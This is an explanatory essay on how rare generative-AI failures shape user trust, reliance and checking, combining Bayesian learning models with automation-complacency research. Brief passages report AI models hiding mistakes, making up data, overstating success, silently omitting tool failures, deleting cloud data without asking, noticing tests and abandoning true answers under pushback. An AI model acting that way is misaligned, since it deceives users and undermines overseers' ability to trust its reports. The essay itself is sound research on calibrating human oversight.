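# How rare failures of generative AI tools affect user trust

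## What counts as trust, and why rare failures are hard to learn from

A generative AI tool is software built on a model that produces text, code, images or actions on request. Chatbots are the most familiar kind, and coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, are another. These tools are right most of the time but occasionally wrong in ways their users did not expect. It is not obvious whether these failures leave users too distrustful, too complacent, or checking about as much as they should. Much of the vocabulary for this question comes from older research on pilots and other operators of automated systems, and it needs some adjusting to fit chatbots.

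Suppose a paralegal uses an AI assistant to summarise contracts and correspondence, and reads the summaries instead of the originals. Suppose also that about 1 summary in 200 is materially wrong, meaning that someone acting on it would do the wrong thing. For example, a summary might give a notice period of 30 days when the contract requires 90. At ten summaries a day, the paralegal would receive a bad one about once a month, and it would look just like the accurate ones.

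### Trust, reliance and checking

Trust is a user's belief that a tool will do what the user needs, and researchers usually measure it by asking users. Reliance is acting on the tool's output, which can be observed in behaviour. Checking is the effort a user makes to find out whether an output is right before using it. In ordinary speech "she trusts it" can mean any of these, but a user can easily show one without the others. The paralegal may say in a survey that she has doubts about the assistant and still forward every summary without opening the original, because the originals run to eighty pages and she is behind. Her colleague may think the assistant is excellent and check everything because the firm requires it. The colleague would score as more trusting on a questionnaire, but a log of opened documents would show that the paralegal relies on the assistant more. So a study that finds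 a failure lowered trust doesn't establish whether anybody checked more afterwards.

A user's trust is calibrated when it tracks the tool's actual reliability on each kind of task. Suppose the assistant errs once in 20 documents that are full of tables and once in 2,000 plain letters. If one document in eleven is full of tables, the overall error rate is 1 in 200. A user whose trust matches that average trusts the assistant far too much with tables and too little with letters. Accepting wrong outputs is called overreliance, and rejecting correct ones is called underreliance.

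Complacency is checking a usually reliable system less than the risk warrants. Automation bias is letting a machine's advice replace one's own search for and weighing of information. Researchers had typically treated these as separate problems, but Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Automation bias leads to two sorts of error. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice, as when the paralegal puts the 30-day notice period in the calendar. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the summary leaves out an indemnity clause and she never learns that the contract has one. With a summariser, omissions are probably harder to catch, since every sentence in the summary may be true.

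An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its user did not expect and cannot immediately explain. For example, an assistant asked only for a summary might also email it to the other side's lawyers. The first failure is the first error a user encounters after a run of correct performance. Some people stop using a tool altogether after it makes an error, which psychologists call algorithm aversion if the tool does better than the alternative. A paralegal shows this aversion if she goes back to writing her own summaries out of caution, even though she gets 1 in 50 wrong and the tool makes fewer errors.

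### Too much or too little, compared with what

Calling a user "too distrustful" or "too complacent" means little unless we know how much she should check the tool's work. The right amount depends on how often the tool errs, how much harm an error does, how much effort a check takes and how likely the check is to catch the error. Reading every contract in full would catch nearly every error but defeat the purpose of using the assistant. Checking nothing would be reckless for a merger agreement but reasonable for an office newsletter.

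A missed error is not in itself evidence of complacency. A paralegal who sensibly checks a random one in ten summaries against the originals will miss about nine in ten of the bad ones, and an observer who sees only the misses will think she is careless. A clean record doesn't show that she checked enough either, since she may have been lucky.

One person can also be too distrustful and too complacent at once. The paralegal may accept the tool's tables without checking them but check its letters more closely than necessary. Or her questionnaire answers may suggest distrust while her behavior at work suggests complacency.

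### How generative tools differ from an autopilot or an alarm

Anyone can count a smoke alarm's misses and false alarms, because the alarm either sounds or doesn't, and there either is a fire or isn't. A generative tool's failures are harder to count because its output is open-ended. If a summary is right in nine sentences and wrong in the tenth, the failure rate depends on whether one counts sentences or whole summaries. Aigazine reported that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, about 0.8% of claims were incorrect, while 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error.

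A language model that goes wrong generally keeps writing, without the kind of warning an autopilot sounds when it disconnects. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's published account of how it tested the model, describes a test of this (OpenAI, 2026). Testers set a task that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the model's final message failed to mention the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. Despite this improvement, the problem has not gone away. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports six cases, disclosed by OpenAI in September, of models hiding mistakes and making up data.

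A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no source, written in the same assured prose as the text around it. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, researchers at the Open Data Institute, a British research body, noted that people follow wrong advice from automated systems partly because they overlook the cues that signal an error. Fluent prose offers few such cues, and citations are only a partial safeguard. The Decoder described results from HalluHard, a test whose graders judge separately whether a reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. On research questions, web search cut the rate of wrong references for Claude Opus 4.5, now an older model, from 38.6% to 7%, but errors in the claimed content fell only from 83.9% to 29.5%. A user who checks only that a cited paper exists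 can therefore still miss the more common error, a claim that the paper doesn't support.

Ability is also uneven across tasks. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) calls it "jagged": leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, but struggled to count the objects in an image or recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. Some of those weaknesses may have disappeared since. But success at a hard task is still much weaker evidence that a tool can do an easy one than it would be for a human colleague, which makes it difficult for users to judge what the tool can do.

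A maker can replace the model behind a chatbot without the user noticing, so someone who has spent months learning where a tool fails may have learnt about a version that is no longer in use. One name may also cover more than one version. According to a footnote in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chat mode differs slightly from the one in the company's test results.

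A user can learn a tool's error rate only from ground-truth feedback, which means finding out from an outside source whether an output was right. The paralegal gets this feedback when she reads the original, or when a missed notice date causes a dispute months later. A failure she notices lowers her trust, but a bad summary that she neither checks nor hears about seems to her like a good one and raises it. She will therefore tend to think the assistant is better than it is, and the less she checks, the more she will overestimate it.

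Users do not get the missing feedback by asking the assistant whether it is sure. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on a study, backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which all 15 models gave up accurate answers about climate after users pushed back. If a model will retract a true statement under pressure, its retraction is weak evidence that the original answer was wrong.

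### How often current tools err

In tests from the second half of 2026, failure rates ranged from less than one in a thousand to more than one in two, depending on the task and on what the tester counted as a failure.

The task nearest to the paralegal's is answering from a document that the user supplies. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, an industry analyst's test updated in August 2026, checked whether models would make up figures by using 204 questions about figures that a long document did not contain. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, scored 100%, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 only 81.4%. This failure is now rare for the best models, but 204 questions are too few to show how rare. A tool that failed on average once in 200 questions would still have a better than one in three chance of a perfect score.

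Whole summaries are harder to grade. Vectara, a company that runs a public leaderboard, has each model summarise a fixed set of articles. An automatic detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and scores under 0.5 count as hallucinations. This kind of detector flags statements that the article does not support, so it could easily pass a summary that left out the indemnity clause.

Serious misbehaviour by coding agents is rarer still, on OpenAI's own figures. The company took 54,218 coding tasks from past internal use and had GPT-6 Astra redo the final turn of each in a simulated workspace. An automated monitor flagged 34 of the results, about 1 in 1,600, for behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without asking. This wording is close to a definition of automation surprise. The monitor also gave milder flags, for things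 like overstating confidence or success, on 13.62% of tasks. The rates for outside users could well differ, because these numbers come from a simulation of one company's internal work, and in 9.6% of the runs the model's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test.

Results differ for recall of specialist facts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests this with questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, excluding those that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score, in effect the share right minus the share wrong, was 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the remaining tenth. Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher net score, 54, but fewer right answers, with roughly 59% right and 5% wrong based on its published figures. Gemini's profile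 may be safer for a user who cannot check the answers, because declining to answer signals a failure, and generative tools mostly lack such signals.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not correct. The lowest rate, 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, therefore does not mean that 4% of all its answers were wrong.

At launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also tests its models on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and it warns that error rates in these tests are much higher than in production. The same caution applies to most published rates because testers tend to pick questions that are hard for models.

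Even allowing for that, AI tools do badly on some everyday subjects. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports research in which major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. In the climate study that IBTimes UK covered, accuracy on policy analysis fell to 33.8%.

Results for civic information are more mixed. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the repeated answers to 22 of those questions. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive topics. The recurring errors were presenting outdated figures as current and giving rules that hold in one part of the United Kingdom as if they held everywhere. News questions are harder still.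 In August, Full Fact (2026) found several models giving misinformation about fake images and false claims then circulating, even after the charity had published its own fact-checks. A year earlier, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a test by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, had found that assistants routinely misrepresented the news.

The best models now rarely fail when they work from a supplied document, and serious unrequested actions are rare in routine coding. Failures are still common when the facts are obscure, recent or local, or when the question calls for judgement. Average failure rates hide this difference. The Open Data Institute benchmarked 11 models on more than 22,000 questions about British government services, and singled out high variance and "long tails" as undermining trust. Users often bring both kinds of task to the same chat.

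### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use mathematical models of learning to work out what a user could reasonably conclude from a given run of successes and failures, which helps them judge whether a user is "complacent". In experiments with operators of automated systems, researchers can arrange long runs of correct performance, decide when the machine fails, and observe how closely people monitor it before and after.

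Experiments with AI tools expose participants to open-ended, fluent output. An experimenter can show an error to only some participants to isolate the effect of seeing it, or leave an error unmentioned to measure how many people catch it. Records of real use, such as logs and incident reports, are the best guide to what people do over months when their own work is at stake, although logs seldom reveal why. Surveys and interviews can reveal belief, which is trust in the strict sense, but they are a poor guide to reliance. Disclosure is any information about a tool's errors that users get from the tool or its maker, before, during or after use. Trials of disclosure can show whether it changes how much users check, and whether they do the extra checking on the outputs that are wrong.

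## What models of learning predict

A user who knew how often a tool fails could work out how much to check its output. Most users have to learn the failure rate from their own use, and they learn it slowly and unevenly when failures are rare.

### How often a user meets a rare failure

Suppose the paralegal's assistant gets 1 summary in 200 materially wrong and, for now, that she notices every error. If errors fall at random, the chance that she meets none in her first 100 summaries is 0.995^100, or about 61%. Among 1,000 such paralegals, about 606 would have seen no failure by then, 304 would have seen one and 90 would have seen two or more. Those with a single failure would have seen the tool err at twice its real rate. The same tool therefore gives some users grounds for too much trust and others grounds for too little, even without any psychological bias.

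A record without errors is also weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. To be 95% confident that the assistant fails less than once in 200 summaries, the paralegal would need to fully check about 600 in a row without finding an error, which would take 60 working days at ten a day. If the assistant fails once in 200 and she checks only a random one in ten, she has about a 30% chance of finding no errors in a working year of 2,400 summaries, while about 11 wrong ones go out unchecked.

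Real failures cluster in certain tasks, which makes users' experiences differ even more. At the error rates given earlier, a colleague who handles only letters (1 error in 2,000) has a 95% chance of seeing no errors in her first hundred, while one who handles only tables (1 in 20) has less than a 1% chance. The two could disagree sharply about how reliable the assistant is, even though each is right about her own work.

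### A sharp fall and a slow recovery

A Bayesian learner starts with a belief and revises it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. Statisticians often represent this learner's belief about a success rate as a Beta distribution, which amounts to running counts of successes and failures. A paralegal who starts at Beta(9,1) reasons as if she had seen nine good AI summaries and one bad one, so she expects 1 in 10 to be wrong.

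After 50 good summaries, her counts are 59 and 1, and her estimate of the failure rate has fallen to 1 in 60, or 1.7%. If the next summary is bad, the counts become 59 and 2, and the estimate nearly doubles to 2 in 61, or 3.3%. That change is 59 times as large as the one another good summary would have made. She would then need 59 more good summaries to bring the estimate back to 1 in 60.

A sharp drop in trust followed by a slow recovery is not in itself irrational. Anyone learning about a reliable tool should react this way, and the longer the tool's clean record before the failure, the longer the recovery takes. After 500 good summaries, it would take another 509 to offset one failure. To show that users overreact, a researcher has to show that they react more than their earlier beliefs and experience justify. This benchmark assumes that the tool stays the same, so a user who suspects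 that the maker has quietly replaced the model has good reason to react more strongly.

Researchers often find that failures move trust more than successes do. In an experiment with an image-recognition aid, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, found that trust fell about three times as much after wrong advice as it rose after right advice. A Bayesian learner who thought the aid 75% reliable would show the same three-to-one imbalance without giving failures any extra weight. But she would also show a larger imbalance with a better aid, and Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. People seem to follow the Bayesian pattern only roughly.

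Some models of trust give failures more weight than successes. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, kept the two running counts of successes and failures but let a failure add a different amount to its count than a success adds to its own. They fitted these amounts separately to the trust ratings of each of 39 people, who had each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. For most people, a failure counted for more than a success. The model's predictions typically differed from the actual ratings by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1.

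If the tool's reliability is r, and s and f are the weights on successes and failures, trust in this model eventually settles at

r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

If failures and successes carry equal weight, trust settles at r, the true reliability. In one illustration, Guo and Yang use a failure weight f of 50 and a success weight s of 20. With those weights, a user of the 1-in-200 assistant would end up trusting it as if it failed once in 81 uses, and more experience would not correct the error.

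But the formula assumes that she sees every failure. If she notices only one in ten and counts the rest as successes, the same weights lead her to estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 800. Although she overreacts to every failure she sees, her estimate is still only a quarter of the true rate. The two errors cancel out only if she notices about 40% of failures.

These weights may not apply to tools that rarely fail, because the simulated drones were wrong on 10% to 30% of trials. An average trust curve may also describe few actual users, because trust changes differently from person to person. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into "Bayesian decision makers", "oscillators" and "disbelievers", and *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) again found three types among people working with a threat detector.

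### How much checking is enough

A check is worth making when

p × L × d > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, L is the loss if a wrong output gets through, d is the chance that the check catches the error, and c is the cost of the check. The table applies the rule to the paralegal's work, with invented but plausible sums.

| Output and check | p | L | d | p × L × d | c | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
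| Contract summary, read the whole contract | 1 in 200 | £20,000 | 0.9 | £90 | £40 | Yes |
| The same, after the tool improves | 1 in 2,000 | £20,000 | 0.9 | £9 | £40 | No |
| The same improved tool, look up the notice clause only | 1 in 2,000 | £20,000 | 0.3 | £3 | £2 | Yes |
| Summary of a routine letter, skim the letter | 1 in 200 | £100 | 0.9 | £0.45 | £2 | No |

In the second row, the tool has become ten times as reliable, and the paralegal is right to stop reading contracts in full, because a full reading is no longer worthwhile once failures are rarer than about 1 in 450. A careful person can therefore be right to check less as a tool becomes more reliable. The third row shows that she still shouldn't stop checking altogether, since a quick check for the most damaging kind of error can be worthwhile even when failures are far too rare to justify a full reading.

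A user choosing between a quick check and a thorough one should compare the extra cost of the thorough check with the extra errors it catches. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives this rule for chains of AI agents that pass work to one another. Moving from the quick look to the full reading costs the paralegal another £38, and the expected saving is £60 at the old failure rate but £6 at the new one. The paper's formula also reduces the benefit of a check by the chance that the next step introduces a new error. If the paralegal mistypes one date in ten, even a perfect check of the summary protects only nine calendar entries in ten.

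A check is useful only if some result would change what the user does next. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave language models 74 constructed scenarios in which they took the role of a person deciding whether to test an unreliable partner. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of them, and in 17 the available tests would have been useless even if they were free. In one scenario, six of the seven models made the error of overchecking by running a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

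Paying for a more reliable tool is an alternative to checking. In a worked example in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), a cheap model hallucinates 20% of the time and a more expensive one 13%. Using the cheap model and verifying more is better if fewer than about a quarter of users stand to lose heavily from an error. Above that share, the more expensive model is worth its price.

On this account, complacency means checking less than the rule requires, given what the user could have known about p. This definition answers an objection by Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that calling behaviour complacent amounts to blaming operators for failing to detect signals.

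Researchers have to work out the right amount of checking separately for each task. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* did this for a flight simulation with one automated task, where the best way to divide attention did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Participants with constantly reliable automation still monitored it suboptimally.

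People seem to weigh something like L, the loss from an undetected error. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 51% of participants said they verified outputs selectively, 38% said always and 11% said never, and a quarter described deciding by the likely consequences of an error. But the person who does the checking often doesn't bear the loss. The paralegal gives up her evening to read the contract, while the client bears the loss from a missed notice date. She could correctly weigh her time against the consequences for herself and still check less than the client needs.

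### Rare events in experience and in description

The rule needs a value for p, and people treat the same p differently depending on how they learned it. Psychologists call a choice a "decision from description" when people read the odds, and a "decision from experience" when they know only the outcomes they have seen.

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which 100 students chose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see its outcomes, before choosing one to play for real money. One of the six problems resembles the paralegal's. It offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is like checking the work, and the gamble is like risking an unchecked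 error. The gamble's average loss was slightly larger. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons.

Students who read the odds chose as if the rare event were more likely than it was, as researchers had expected from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. Students who learned from experience chose as if the rare event were less likely than it was. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

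Barron and Erev had found the same underweighting in 2003, when they had people choose repeatedly and see the result each time. Given a choice between an 80% chance of winning 4 and a sure 3, 63% of their participants chose the gamble, compared with 20% in Kahneman and Tversky's study, where people read the odds. Barron and Yechiam (2009) report in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* that people took the gamble with the possible loss of 32 in 60% of choices over 400 rounds.

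One explanation is that people rely on small samples. The median student in the button study pressed the buttons only 15 times in total, and 78% of the students met the rare event less often than its true odds implied. Erev (2024) shows in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* that most samples of size k will miss an event of probability p whenever (1 − p)^k is greater than one half. This applies to samples of up to 13 for a 1-in-20 event, and up to 138 summaries, or nearly three weeks' work, for the paralegal's 1-in-200 failure. Long experience doesn't remove the problem if, as Erev argues, people consult only a few past cases each time they decide. A user who has read 2,000 summaries but goes by the last 50 is as likely to miss the failure as someone who has read only 50.

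Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, objected that this result came from sampling error, not from how people think. If a student never sees the rare loss, ignoring it is a normal response to an unrepresentative sample. When they reanalysed the original data using the frequencies each student had seen, most choices fitted prospect theory. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the odds afterwards. The estimates closely tracked what the students had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97. Prospect theory fitted 40% of choices when Fox and Hadar used the true odds, and 63% when they used the students' estimates.

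In later experiments, people still underweighted rare outcomes even when an unlucky sample could not explain it. In one that Erev reviews, participants chose between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, and they knew these odds from the start. Before they had any feedback, 51% chose the certain loss. Within five rounds of seeing results, they were taking the gamble 65% of the time.

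Barron and Yechiam had 24 participants choose repeatedly between a certain loss of 3 points and a gamble with the same average loss, which lost 20 points in exactly 15 of 100 rounds. All participants saw the same fixed sequence, with the results of both options displayed every round. They took the gamble 74% of the time. Yet when asked during the second half how likely the next loss was, they answered 27% on average, when the observed frequency was about 16%. Fifteen of the 24 both overestimated the risk and underweighted it in their choices. A questionnaire would have shown that these people trusted the gamble too little, although they relied on it heavily.

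A preference for gambling when facing losses could explain part of that result, but the pattern held in a second study that also included gains. Sampling error probably accounts for most of the gap in the original button experiment, as Fox and Hadar argued, but it does not fully explain how people behave when they choose repeatedly. Marchiori, Di Guida and Erev (2015), in *Noisy retrieval models of over- and undersensitivity to rare events*, attribute underweighting to small samples drawn from memory, and overweighting to people confusing the current task with others they have met.

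The dispute matters for what to tell users. If unlucky samples fully explained the problem, giving users an accurate failure rate would correct it. If people also drift towards their recent experience when they know the odds, a single warning will lose its effect over time. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, proposes a formula for this drift in which a stated error rate counts for as much as some number of observed results. Suppose a maker truthfully states a failure rate of 1 in 200, and the paralegal gives the statement as much weight as 20 summaries. After 100 summaries with no visible failure, she behaves as if the rate were 1 in 1,200 and, in Trattner's model, checks less. At the true rate, about 61% of users would see no failure in 100 summaries even if they noticed every error. So far Trattner has tested the model only in simulations.

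These findings suggest that people will grow complacent about generative AI's failures when they use it themselves and become alarmed when they learn of the failures from the news. Hertwig and colleagues give a parallel from medicine, where a parent who reads that 1 vaccinated child in 14,000 has a seizure may worry more than a doctor who has vaccinated hundreds of children and seen none. In a law firm, a partner who reads about invented citations in court filings may want to ban an AI assistant whose output the paralegals have stopped checking.

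This is an inference until someone tests it on AI tools. The rare events in the button experiment had probabilities of 2.5% to 20%, far above 1 in 200, and participants in the repeated games saw every outcome immediately. News reports also differ from the descriptions used in the experiments, because a story about one invented citation seldom gives an error rate.

### What happens just after a surprise

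A Bayesian learner reacts to a failure at once and then recovers steadily, but people's choices after a rare event are less orderly. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) compared language models with 110 people in repeated games. In one game, people could choose to receive zero points or play a gamble that gained 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise. They chose the gamble 71% of the time, although it lost points on average.

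After a rare loss, people who had just gambled switched to the safe option 33% of the time, compared with 22% after a win. But people who had just played safe and watched the gamble lose also switched more often, moving to the gamble 58% of the time, compared with 48% after seeing it win. Psychologists call this pattern "surprise triggers change". If it holds for AI tools, an unexpected failure could lead some careful users to check less. That seems less likely when users know why they check, whereas the game gave participants no reasons for choosing either option.

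The effect of a rare event on people's choices also rises and falls. It drops to its lowest about three choices after the event, peaks some 11 to 16 choices after it, and then fades. Researchers call this the wavy recency effect. Erev explains it by proposing that people look for past moments that resemble the present one and choose what worked best then. In his example, a player is in the 64th round of a game in which 10% of rounds are losses. She can draw on about 44 similar moments if the last three rounds went well, but fewer than five if one of them was a loss. Just after a loss, she is therefore relying on a very small sample, and small samples often contain no rare losses. Relying on similar past moments is sensible if the environment changes, as it does when a developer updates a model.

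Stated beliefs can move in the opposite direction from behaviour. After a loss, Barron and Yechiam's participants gambled 56% of the time instead of 77%, yet they put the chance of another loss at 18% instead of 28%. They seem to have felt that one loss made another less likely. A study that asks users about trust right after a failure could therefore easily find a different effect from one that counts how often they check the tool's output two weeks later. The lag of 11 to 16 choices comes from quick button-pressing games, and there is no reason to expect the same lag for legal summaries.

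### Failures that users never hear about

Participants in most of these experiments found out what each choice would have paid. Users of real tools often don't, and what they learn depends on what they choose. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model a doctor who repeatedly decides whether to perform a biopsy, using her own judgement and a machine's recommendation. She learns whether the machine was right only if she performs the biopsy, and she then updates her belief about the machine by Bayes' rule. If she doesn't perform it, she draws no conclusion about the machine.

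Suppose a doctor uses a machine's advice to decide which patients to biopsy for tumours. If the machine is better than she is but tumours are rare enough, she never becomes sure that it is better. While she trusts it, she does biopsies only when it recommends them, and so many find nothing that her trust falls. When she goes back to her own judgement, she sees how the machine would have done on her cases, and her trust rises again. She keeps overruling the machine from time to time, indefinitely. If the machine is worse than she is and tumours are common, she may become permanently convinced that it is better, because most of the biopsies it recommends find a tumour and she never sees the tumours it missed.

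People can therefore overrule a good machine because they lack feedback, even if they don't dislike machines. In Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, Gurkan recommends learning from machines "constantly, not just selectively". This is harder with a generative tool, because a user who acts on its output may still never learn that it left something out.

Denrell and March (2001) described a related problem in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They named it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. Undeserved bad impressions tend to outlast undeserved good ones, because someone who avoids a thing after a bad early experience never learns that she was unlucky, while someone who continues after a good one learns from further experience if she was too hopeful.

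The Bayesian paralegal can fall into this trap without reasoning badly. She gets 1 in 50 of her own summaries wrong. After 50 good summaries from the assistant, she estimates its failure rate at 1 in 60, slightly better than her own. After one failure, her estimate rises to about 1 in 30, worse than her own. If she then goes back to writing her own summaries, she will never see the 39 further good ones that would bring her estimate down to 1 in 50, and it will stay at more than six times the real rate. Each step follows from the evidence she has, though an observer would call this algorithm aversion. Her mistake is to ignore what she could learn by continuing to use the assistant.

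Good impressions of generative tools can also last, because a user who carries on without checking sees few of the results that would correct her. Checking a small random share of outputs would protect her. If she reads one contract in twenty in full, at £40 each, this costs an average of £2 per summary. The rule for checking omits this benefit because it includes only the value of catching an error in the output being checked. A user who believes that failures are very rare may correctly conclude from the rule that no single check is worth making, and then fail to notice when an update makes the tool worse.

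Checking less may also make later checks less effective. In Trattner's model, people keep the ability to judge claims mainly by checking claims themselves, and reading an explanation without having checked adds little. A tool that seems infallible would then slowly lower d, the chance that its user catches an error when she checks. A user who believed the tool was fallible would keep more of her skill, even if she never encountered an error. Workplace rules that require a real check would have the same effect, whatever she believed about the tool.

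### When developers respond to how much users check

All of these models treat the tool's reliability as fixed. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) lets it depend on the users. The paper defines trust as reduced monitoring, which is closer to what other researchers call reliance. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which more successful strategies spread through a population. Developers in the model either pay extra to build a safe tool or save the money and risk a penalty. Users can always adopt the tool, never adopt it, check every round and stop using it when they find it unsafe, or start by checking every round and then relax. With the paper's main settings, a trusting user who follows the last strategy checks three rounds and, if all are safe, checks each of the remaining seven with a probability of one in four. On average, she does less than half as much checking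 as someone who never relaxes.

Over the long run, the population can settle into one of three states: developers build unsafe tools that nobody uses, unsafe tools that everybody uses, or safe tools that everybody uses. The last state is stable when the penalty for unsafe tools exceeds the extra cost of safety.

The effort required for checking strongly affects how users and developers end up behaving. Bashir and colleagues ran simulations with a penalty of only a fifth of the cost of safety. When checking took little effort, enough users stayed watchful to keep developers honest. When it took moderate effort, behaviour cycled: developers behaved well, users stopped checking to save effort, developers cut corners, and users became watchful again. When checking took a lot of effort, users first adopted the tool without checking, developers took advantage, and most users eventually gave it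 up.

In the model, checking also protects other people, because it puts pressure on the developer to keep the failure rate, p, low. When the paralegal stops reading contracts because checking is no longer worthwhile for her, she removes a little of that pressure. If everyone follows the same reasoning, p may rise. Even if each user follows the rule and checks the right amount for themselves at a given p, users as a group could be checking too little.

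The result depends on the strong assumptions that every check reveals the truth, users differ only in their strategies, and unsafe tools come from developers who chose to save money. The model also leaves out rare, accidental failures, so a user who finds a fault can conclude that the developer made the tool unsafe to save money. A real user who finds one wrong summary may be using a carelessly made tool or a carefully made one that errs once in 200 summaries.

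## Experiments with operators of automated systems

Since the 1980s, psychologists have measured what people conclude from a tool's record, mostly in studies of pilots and of students trained to run simulated industrial plants.

### Where the problem came from

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a problem with automation in factories and on flight decks. Designers automate a job because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator has little to do most of the time, so her skills fade. When she does have to step in, something unusual has gone wrong and she needs more skill than average.

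Bainbridge doubted that people could reliably monitor automated systems. She cited experiments on vigilance, the ability to keep looking out for rare signals, which suggested that even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. She expected operators to stop monitoring a system properly once it had worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log would not solve this, she argued, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

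Bainbridge opposed making machines fail more often to keep operators alert, because she thought operators would stop trusting the machines. She cited a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but the errors in a fluent summary are not obvious.

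Airliners provided much of the early evidence. Many have a flight management system, a computer that steers the aircraft along a programmed route and sometimes changes mode without a command from the pilot. In a survey by the researcher Earl Wiener in the late 1980s, about 55% of pilots with more than a year's experience on the Boeing 757 agreed that its automation still surprised them. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, followed up by asking 887 pilots of the Boeing 737-300 to describe particular surprises, and received 135 replies.

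In one case, the aircraft flew level past the point where it should have started its descent because the crew had not updated the cruising altitude in the computer after air traffic control changed it. When they eventually realised this, the computer made up for the delay with a descent so fast that it set off an alert at air traffic control. Another 54 reports concerned entries that the computer rejected because three slightly different versions of its software were in use. Chatbot users may have similar trouble when a company replaces the model. Because pilots were asked specifically for surprises, the survey cannot show how common they are, but the pilots were still encountering them after an average of 944 hours flying the 737-300.

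Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, concluded that surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediate instruction, its user doesn't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about its actions. A coding agent left to work alone for an hour can easily meet all three conditions. Flight crews usually discovered that they had misunderstood the system when the aircraft did something unexpected, and seldom from the displays. In Boeing research quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), pilots failed to notice 30% to 40% of mode changes, even though a green box on the main flight display highlighted each one.

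A pilot can see that the aircraft has not descended, but a paralegal has no similar cue when an AI-generated summary gives the wrong notice period.

### Failures that operators miss

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated monitor checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the monitor detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

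After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant monitor were substantially worse at catching its misses than those with the alternating one. In another experiment, participants had only the monitoring to do, without the steering and fuel tasks, and they caught failures very efficiently however reliable the automation was. People could therefore do the monitoring, but did it badly when other work competed for their attention. The paralegal who is behind with her work is in much the same position.

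The steadiness itself seems to have made people less watchful. A high success rate does not fully explain the result, because the constant condition included a monitor that missed malfunctions at a steady rate. The failure rate may also matter. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, although they still did worse than people working without automation. A generative tool's reliability varies from task to task, not from one ten-minute period to the next, and it is unknown whether that kind of variation would keep users alert.

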